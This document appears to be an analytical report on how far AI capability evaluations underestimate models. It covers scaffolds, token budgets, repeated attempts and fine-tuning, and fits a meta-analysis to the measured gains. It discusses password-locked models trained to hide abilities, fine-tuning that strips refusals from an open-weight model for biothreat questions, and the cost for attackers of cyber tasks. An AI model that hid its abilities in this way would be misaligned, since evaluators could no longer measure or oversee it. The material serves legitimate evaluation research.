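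How much a scaffold helps probably also depends on what the model was trained to do. Developers have trained their models heavily on coding, because it is valuable to them and programs can check many of the answers. This would explain why simple scaffolds now do well on SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks. Models have had less practice at other kinds of work. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, for instance, the company thought many of Claude's mistakes came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. But even after heavy training, the choice of scaffold can make a large difference, as it does on CORE-Bench Hard, because a scaffold can make it awkward for a model to use what it has learned.

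## Gains from larger token budgets

Testers can also let a model work for longer by giving it a larger token budget, without changing the prompt or scaffold. This takes no new idea or retraining, so anyone with enough money can do it on the day a model comes out. But they have to pay for the extra tokens on every task, whereas they only have to write a better prompt once.

Token budgets for agents look enormous partly because they usually count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its record before each step, so with a record of 100,000 tokens it uses about ten million tokens in 100 steps.

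### One long attempt or many short ones

A larger budget can pay for one long attempt, in which the model explores, tests its work and fixes its mistakes. It can also pay for many fresh attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%.

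Generating many answers only helps if someone can recognise the right one. An attacker can see whether an exploit opened the system, and a programmer can run tests. But a patient who asks for a diagnosis ten times can't tell which answer is right. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, a random pick is still right only 5% of the time. Majority voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

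The formula also fails if testers apply it to an average score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average score is 5%, which the formula converts to 40% after ten attempts per task. The model would be expected to solve only about 33%, and more attempts could not raise that above 50%.

Scoring errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts one in 2,000 bad answers, a hundred wrong attempts at a question have about a 5% chance of producing a false success. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions graded by a language model. The grader had wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the gains they found from repeated attempts.

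### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from the same AISI study. Its main experiment tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Two earlier sets of AISI cyber tests, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens, bring the total to 12 models.

In the main experiment, context compaction (summarising older parts of the record) began once the record passed 130,000 tokens. Models could resubmit answers, but the software ended the attempt if a judge model found at least three equivalent answers in a row.

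The table compares these budgets with those other testers normally use. Where the usual budgets vary, the table gives the gain over the largest one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0, command-line tasks | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
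| FrontierMath, mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 on its own scale |

The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the gain amounts to one or two more problems solved, and it varied greatly between models.

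AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research for a wider audience, gives a much larger figure for software. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. AISI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

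The results for Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the reported percentage gains are relative. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added only 9.3 points on average, so the last part of that range can't have added 22 points. A relative increase of 22% fits, because the models averaged about 42% at the full budget, which would make the gain about 7.5 points. If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to a gain of about 13 points for a model that ends at 66%, or a log-odds shift of roughly 0.55.

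The software figures of 25% and about 1 point are compatible because most of the improvement comes before the budget reaches the top of the usual range. On TerminalBench, a tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss a good deal of the improvement, while one who allowed 7 million would miss very little. Readers often can't tell what token limit was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no limit.

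On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. This may be because the questions depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks, or because the grader can't tell good answers from better ones. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model giving medical advice in a conversation has no similar way to check its answers.

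### Feedback and the division of a budget

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. The last column shows roughly how large the total budget had to be before ten attempts did better.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
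| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt gets enough tokens to make real progress on the task. Exam questions need relatively few tokens per attempt, but a software task may need more than 2 million.

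The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably an overestimate. An answer seems to have counted as a success in this comparison if it scored above the median of 0.38, and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because grades are too high about as often as they are too low. That is true of an average, but the best of ten grades is likely to be one that is too high. If the errors were normally distributed and independent, an answer that deserved 0.25 would pass about 29% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the errors cluster on particular questions.

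Newer models tended to gain less from fresh attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though again on only 12 problems.

Feedback can also help within a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

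Even the runs without feedback were scored generously. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, although the model didn't know which one that was. A user who had to choose among the submissions would do worse. The difference may be small for a programmer with a good set of tests, but nobody can supply the correct answer to an open research question.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied how to divide a budget on tasks with no perfect answer, such as making a program run faster. They tested four coding agents on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens per session, and used Elo ratings to compare the best solution found so far at different budgets. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

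On this scale, making ten times as many fresh attempts adds 400 points, whatever the task, because the best attempt is ten times as likely to be in a group with ten times as many equally good attempts. Within one session, the agents often improved faster than this rate at first. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than this rate in the pooled results, so starting again would have been a better use of the tokens.

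Liu and colleagues then used the point where the two rates cross to decide how long a session should be. On one packing puzzle, this meant dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions, which did 264 Elo points better than one long session and 355 better than ten short ones. Those gaps correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Three is unlikely to be the best number everywhere, since the crossing point varied by agent and task. A tester who tries only one long session, or only many short ones, can still underestimate what the model can do with the same total number of tokens.

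### Late successes on cyber tasks

Cyber tasks suit large budgets because the model can check whether an attack has worked. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran private cyber tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt and 1,000 turns, respectively. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

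Older models mostly wasted large token budgets because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failure. Models released in November 2025 kept improving for longer as they used more tokens. The samples were large enough to show this but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to a model's score. In its example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

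Each attempt still costs little. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. At $10 each, five attempts at all 71 tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite would cost about $3,500 per model, which is affordable for a government institute. Longer tasks and more repetitions would quickly raise the total cost.

An attacker may care more about the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that work. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, each success costs $200. The cost per success falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a test budget. That seems reasonable for estimating what a thrifty attacker would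 do, but testers who want to know the model's limit need a larger budget, since the model may solve some of the hardest tasks only in a much longer attempt.

All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the threshold for improvement was only one point per tenfold increase in tokens. No model AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI expects token prices to keep falling. If they do, an attacker with the same amount of money can afford longer attempts each year, and the elicitation gap for that attacker can widen without any new technique.

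### Time horizons and the length of tasks

AISI measures cyber time horizons at an 80% success rate. The best models' horizon is about 2 hours under its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI estimates that it rises to about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI described the suite in May 2026, the longest task took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI also said that success rates without the usual limit were too high to calculate a horizon. The newer 14-hour estimate comes from a curve fitted to the scores, and unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the curve extends beyond the data.

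Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The budget explains only part of the difference between 40 to 50 days and AISI's older estimate of 4.7 months, because the older estimate covered an earlier set of models and progress at 2.5 million tokens had since sped up.

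The trend is steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but saw little sign of it on the other three benchmarks in their main experiment. The improvement between generations came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Using fewer tokens contributed less consistently.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one against the time a skilled person would need. The points roughly follow a power law,

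tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. With a fixed limit, the longest tasks run out of tokens first, so the test can make a model look worst on exactly the tasks that matter most for its time horizon.

The token budget can't be the only limit on how long a task models can complete, though. If it were, a budget twenty times larger would extend the horizon at least twentyfold under this law, but AISI's estimate rose only sevenfold. Models also become less reliable as tasks get longer.

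AISI illustrates the law with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These numbers rise much faster than the law implies. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so a week-long task should take at most about 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but going from thousands to billions is roughly a millionfold increase. AISI has yet to publish the full analysis, and the examples are too rough for planning a test.

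*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can handle without writing out their reasoning, found a steeper relationship. A tenfold longer time horizon went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, which would make b about 1.2. This value isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it comes from comparing whole models and the earlier one comes from the cheapest successful run on each task. Still, the two differ too much to support a confident extrapolation from an hour's work to a month's.

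### When extra tokens go unused

The cyber results don't seem to apply equally to METR's software tasks. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed, whereas the cyber results implied that it should lengthen about 2.5 times.

METR's result was preliminary and covered one model in one product, but it fits the software results of McFadyen and colleagues, who found little left to gain beyond about 7 million tokens on TerminalBench. Eight million tokens may have been enough for most of the METR tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve. By contrast, AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark on which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens there to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would take an engineer weeks. The gain from a larger token budget therefore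 depends on how long the tasks are, as well as on whether they are cyber or software tasks.

A larger token budget doesn't help if attempts end before using up the current one. In McFadyen's runs without feedback, the software ended at least 92% of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks because the model kept giving the same answer, and fewer than 8% ran out of tokens. On the fifth, TerminalBench, 34% ran out. On the other four, testers would have to get the model to try something different before more tokens could help.

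Liu and colleagues compared agents with people in a multi-day programming contest. The agents levelled off after about a day, while the best human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook them. The contestants learned about the problem as they worked, which the agents mostly failed to do when given more tokens.

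## Gains from fine-tuning a released model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the model can use what it learns on later tasks. An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches, but it doesn't retain them after the attempt ends. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations (examples of good answers). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

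A developer can fine-tune its own model at any time, and some developers let customers do so online without handing over the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could do the same. The developer can't supervise this training or recall the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous risk assessment of an open-weight model should include the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it.

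### Why a small amount of training can be enough

A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so a model that usually fails at a task may still have a small chance of succeeding. Fine-tuning can turn the rare success into the usual answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe this with an equation borrowed from physics. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

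q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where q(y) is the new probability, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training raises the log-odds of a right answer by 1/β on every problem, which multiplies the odds by e^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the log-odds rise by 10, more than three times the largest shift in the retested pairs. A model that solved a problem once in a thousand attempts before training would solve it about 96% of the time afterward, but one that solved it once in a billion attempts would still succeed only about once in 45,000.

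Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because the model can learn only from answers it produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight would fail more than 99% of the time.

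Demonstrations avoid this difficulty because someone else supplies the successful answer. Li and Liu apply the same equation to supervised fine-tuning by treating an answer as rewarded if it is more common in the demonstrations than in the original model's output. If the original model would never have given a demonstrated answer, the calculation divides by zero, and a change in existing probabilities can no longer explain what the model learned.

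### Elicitation and capability creation

Li and Liu use this breakdown to separate capability elicitation from capability creation. They call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets its *accessible support*. Training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They distinguish four situations:

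| Behaviour before training | What fine-tuning can do | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model already produces it reliably | Stabilise it, as with a required format or style | Elicitation |
| It appears only rarely, over many attempts | Make it common, which can raise a score sharply | Elicitation |
| It depends on a long series of unlikely steps | Reach it with help from search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps | Creation |
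| The model never produces it | Nothing, unless new information comes from outside | Creation |

The type of training doesn't determine whether a model learns something new. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent, and supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can teach new behaviour.

A gain in score doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. Suppose that models A and B both score 20% before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, A solved every problem in a fifth of its attempts, while B solved a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never. With 20 attempts per problem, the original A would have solved about 99% of them, so its gain is elicitation. The original B would still have solved only 20%, so B must have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

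Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while slightly narrowing the range of problems they could solve at all. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, however, could solve a wider range of problems than before.

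Lucky guesses could distort such results. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On the school maths set GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The researchers found the same pattern on coding tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

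Cai and colleagues expanded the range of maths problems that five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could solve. In each of three rounds, they gave a model about 20 worked solutions from a teacher, for problems that it had solved only after dozens of attempts or not at all. They then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME exams, so changes in how the models guess could account for some of the difference. Still, the result matters for open weights because university researchers improved models that other organisations had released.

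Whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or creates one also depends on the budget. A tester who makes 100 attempts will probably miss an ability that appears once in 10,000, but an attacker who makes a million attempts can find it. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget, and they offer no single way to measure it.

Someone who has the weights can use an ability whether fine-tuning elicited it or created it, so both count towards that person's elicitation gap. The distinction matters more for people without the weights. They may be able to elicit an existing ability with a better prompt or more attempts, but they can't use one that only fine-tuning can create unless the developer lets them fine-tune the model. A developer that keeps its weights secure and doesn't offer fine-tuning could therefore treat created abilities as less important, but only as long as the weights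 don't leak.

### Testing methods on deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers don't know an ordinary model's full ability, so they can't measure how much of its elicitation gap a method has closed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities that they could measure. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and compared the results with the model's true ability, which was its score with the password.

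In the coding experiment, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. Other models performed below their ability at maths, at explaining bugs in code, or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On tasks that call for long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer carries more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder for the model to memorise. With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to their password scores on coding, maths and MMLU. They stayed well below their password scores on explaining bugs, probably because the researchers had built up the hidden ability with reinforcement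 learning, which worked better on this task than imitating demonstrations.

Poor demonstrations caused a larger problem. After fine-tuning on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often did far worse than they could with the password. Adding more demonstrations didn't fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, so the test might have understated what Claude 3 could do. The problem should get worse once a model surpasses the people who could write demonstrations for it.

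If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a right answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining bugs, as long as the locked model sometimes answered correctly. It worked much less well in maths, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a good solution to learn from.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. Testers may therefore not need demonstrations of every dangerous task.

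*The Elicitation Game* compares fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's weights. Its researchers used ordinary password locks and also built a tougher lock with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal signals. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with either lock, but activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the tougher lock. A tester who used only prompts could therefore badly underestimate such a model's coding ability, even after measuring its multiple-choice performance correctly.

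These are the only experiments covered here in which researchers could compare the recovered ability with the true one, but the locks are artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of them by fine-tuning, which may make them easy to remove by more fine-tuning. To check this, they trained very small models on a toy task, with the lock present from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number needed was still small.

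The hidden abilities were also unusually easy to find because, in the main experiments, the researchers had trained each model to perform well on the task they then tested. A real model might have an ability its developer never trained for directly, so fine-tuning will probably recover less from real models than from locked ones. The experiments also can't show how much ability an attacker could create.

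### Budgets and gains on released models

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to fine-tune a nearly final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, specialising one copy in biology and another in cybersecurity.

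Fine-tuning raised many biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The released model scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version passed the experts' score of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

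The cybersecurity gains were much smaller. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. On professional-level hacking challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks every version scored 0% without hints. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor having the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for this kind of independent work, so specialised training had less to add.

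OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the level it classes as "High" risk in either field. The company had an interest in this result because the finding contributed to its decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they might have missed some of the model's potential because their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple. But few attackers could match OpenAI's researchers and training system, so the study is a demanding test of what fine-tuning alone could add in 2025.

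In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led group (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 33 of its own successful runs at hacking puzzles from a high-school competition. The fine-tuned model did better than the original on 36 unseen puzzles, whether it had one attempt or several. The whole process took the equivalent of 7.1 hours on one high-end graphics chip, which would cost about $32 at the prices they used. Training for twice as long made the model's answers less varied, so it benefited less from repeated attempts.

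The study's headline gain of more than 40% for under $36 comes from a different method, in which the model rewrote its prompt after each failure. The original success rate was 58% on one attempt, so a relative gain of 40% means a rate of at least 81%. The budget allowed up to 15 rounds of rewriting, and some of the gain came simply from trying again. Fine-tuning used most of the same budget before the model's first real attempt, but its benefit carries over to new tasks. This matters when an attacker gets only one chance, for instance because the target locks an account after failed logins.

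The gain from spending $32 is less certain than the published margins of error suggest, because the test had only 36 puzzles and those margins reflect random variation between runs, not the choice of puzzles. If the gain is real, $32 achieved more on hacking tasks than a budget tens of thousands of times larger did with gpt-oss. The high-school puzzles were much easier than the professional challenges in OpenAI's test, and the Qwen model had probably had far less training as an agent. An attacker's gain may therefore depend more on how much room for improvement the developer's own training left than on the attacker's budget.

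## Turning the measured gains into a prior on the gap

A tester who has just evaluated a new model knows its score but not how much higher a score someone else could get with it. Past cases can be used to form a *prior*, a probability distribution for this gap before anyone has tried to improve on the score. The past gains vary too much to use a simple average, so the calculation has to allow for real differences between cases.

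### The scale and the cases

Log-odds shifts are the best unit because a tester can apply the same shift to any starting score, and the result stays between 0% and 100%. But they exaggerate gains near 100%. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), GPT-5 solved 94.00% of 1,317 maths problems with a plain prompt and 96.36% when prompted to reason step by step. That is only 31 more problems, but the log-odds shift is 0.52, about the same as for a 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Leaving out cases with scores above about 95% is therefore safer.

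A case means one change in elicitation, tested on one benchmark with one model. If a study tested several models on a benchmark, their average counts as one case, because otherwise a single large experiment would outweigh everything else. A new method that did worse than the old one counts as a gain of zero, since users can go back to the old one.

Sixteen cases are available on these terms. Eight are the retested pairs, which are mostly successes. The other eight come from experiments on scaffolds and token budgets, several of which found almost nothing:

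- METR (2026) compared two commercial coding products with its own scaffolds, and neither product did better.
- McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget above the usual level on five benchmarks.
- *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared ReAct with two richer scaffolds. The shift in the table is for the better of the two, averaged over five models on the harder questions.

| Case | Log-odds shift | Standard error |
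|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedQA | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench | 2.37 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ARC-AGI-1 | 1.96 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mathematical Olympiad | 2.56 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 1.37 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, METR's tasks | 0.00 | 0.2 |
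| GPT-5 in Codex, METR's tasks | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Larger budget, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Larger budget, TerminalBench 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Larger budget, FrontierMath | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Larger budget, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Larger budget, HealthBench | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Richer scaffold, GAIA | 0.91 | 0.2 |

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved each shift. For the retested pairs, it comes from the two scores and the number of tasks, assuming 120 puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 and 25 public games for ARC-AGI-3. With n tasks and scores p and q, its square is

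s² = 1/(n·p(1−p)) + 1/(n·q(1−q)).

This error is probably too large, because both scores come from the same tasks and some of the luck cancels out. The errors for the other eight cases are round guesses, but they matter little because the differences between the cases are much larger than chance could explain.

### The random-effects model

A simple average would treat the sixteen shifts as noisy measurements of one true value. A random-effects model instead gives each case its own true shift, θᵢ, and assumes that the true shifts follow a bell curve:

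yᵢ = θᵢ + noise with standard deviation sᵢ,

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here yᵢ is the measured shift, μ is the average true shift and τ is the spread of true shifts between cases. Each case gets the weight wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), so a noisy one such as the Olympiad counts for less. The estimate of μ is the weighted average of the shifts. One standard way to estimate τ is to adjust it until

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² = k − 1,

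where k is the number of cases. If the left side is larger than 15 here, the shifts differ by more than the current τ allows, so τ has to rise.

The result is μ = 0.88 and τ = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.23 on μ. The 95% confidence interval for the average shift runs from about 0.4 to 1.4. But a tester has a single new model, whose true shift could lie well above or below the average. The predictive interval allows for this by including the spread between cases:

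0.88 ± 2.14 × √(0.83² + 0.23²), or about −1.0 to 2.7.

The multiplier of 2.14 is larger than the usual 1.96 because sixteen cases give only a rough estimate of the spread. For a model that first scored 30%, the confidence interval for the average gain corresponds to later scores between 39% and 62%, while the predictive interval corresponds to 14% to 87%. A tester who reported only the first range would greatly overstate how precisely past cases predict a new model's score.

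The interval extends below zero mostly because it comes from a bell curve, even though an actor who can copy the tester's method has a gap of at least zero.

Results left out of the fit provide a rough check. The heavier elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives a shift of 1.2. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites score differences between a general scaffold and SWE-agent for three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 34% to 68%, a shift of 1.4, and GPT-5 went from 12% to 46%, a shift of 1.8. The scores for o4-mini differed by nearly 48 points, which is a shift of at least 2.1 whatever the starting score.

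At the other extreme, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in three scaffolds each. Only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, at 1.7 points, or less than 0.1 in log-odds if the scores were near the middle of the scale. All these results fall inside the predictive interval, but most results would fall inside an interval this wide.

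### Removing cases and benchmarks

The average depends noticeably on which cases go in.

| Cases in the fit | Average μ | Spread τ | 95% predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 0.88 | 0.83 | −1.0 to 2.7 |
| Without GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.9 to 2.4 |
| Without GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.9 to 2.4 |
| Without Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.9 to 2.8 |
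| Without the four ARC cases | 0.61 | 0.73 | −1.1 to 2.3 |
| Only the eight retested pairs | 1.63 | 0.60 | 0.0 to 3.2 |
| Only the other eight | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.5 to 1.0 |

Removing any single case leaves the average between 0.74 and 0.94. Removing the ARC benchmarks has a larger effect because they make up a quarter of the cases and clever scaffolds improve scores on their puzzles by an unusually large amount.

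The two halves of the data barely overlap. The eight retested pairs average 1.63 and the eight other cases average 0.23, so the overall average of 0.88 depends partly on having equal numbers of each. No statistical method can determine the right mix, so the tester has to judge which half the new evaluation resembles more.

### Variables that should shift the prior

The effort that went into the first test matters most. Many of the retested pairs began with a plain prompt or an outdated set-up, while most of the other cases began with a working agent or an already large budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did lighter work on the rest, so the gap is probably wider for the rest. Selective publication also contributes to the difference between 1.63 and 0.23, because people usually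 publish a retest when the score has risen a lot.

The second consideration is how much larger a later user's budget could be, although the ratio of the budgets is a poor guide by itself. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a budget about 80 times larger added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, while one about 600 times larger added almost nothing on HealthBench. A better guide is how fast the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen's team measures this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

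growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

A model that reached 47% at half its budget and 50% at the end was gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. A tester can calculate this rate from existing transcripts. The curve may flatten soon afterwards, so the rate is more useful for choosing between a wide and a narrow prior than for predicting a score at a hundred times the budget.

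The prior should also be higher for tasks that let the model check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving a task (a log-odds shift of about 0.69), after allowing for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run. This may be partly because agents are more likely to reach the testing stage on easier tasks.

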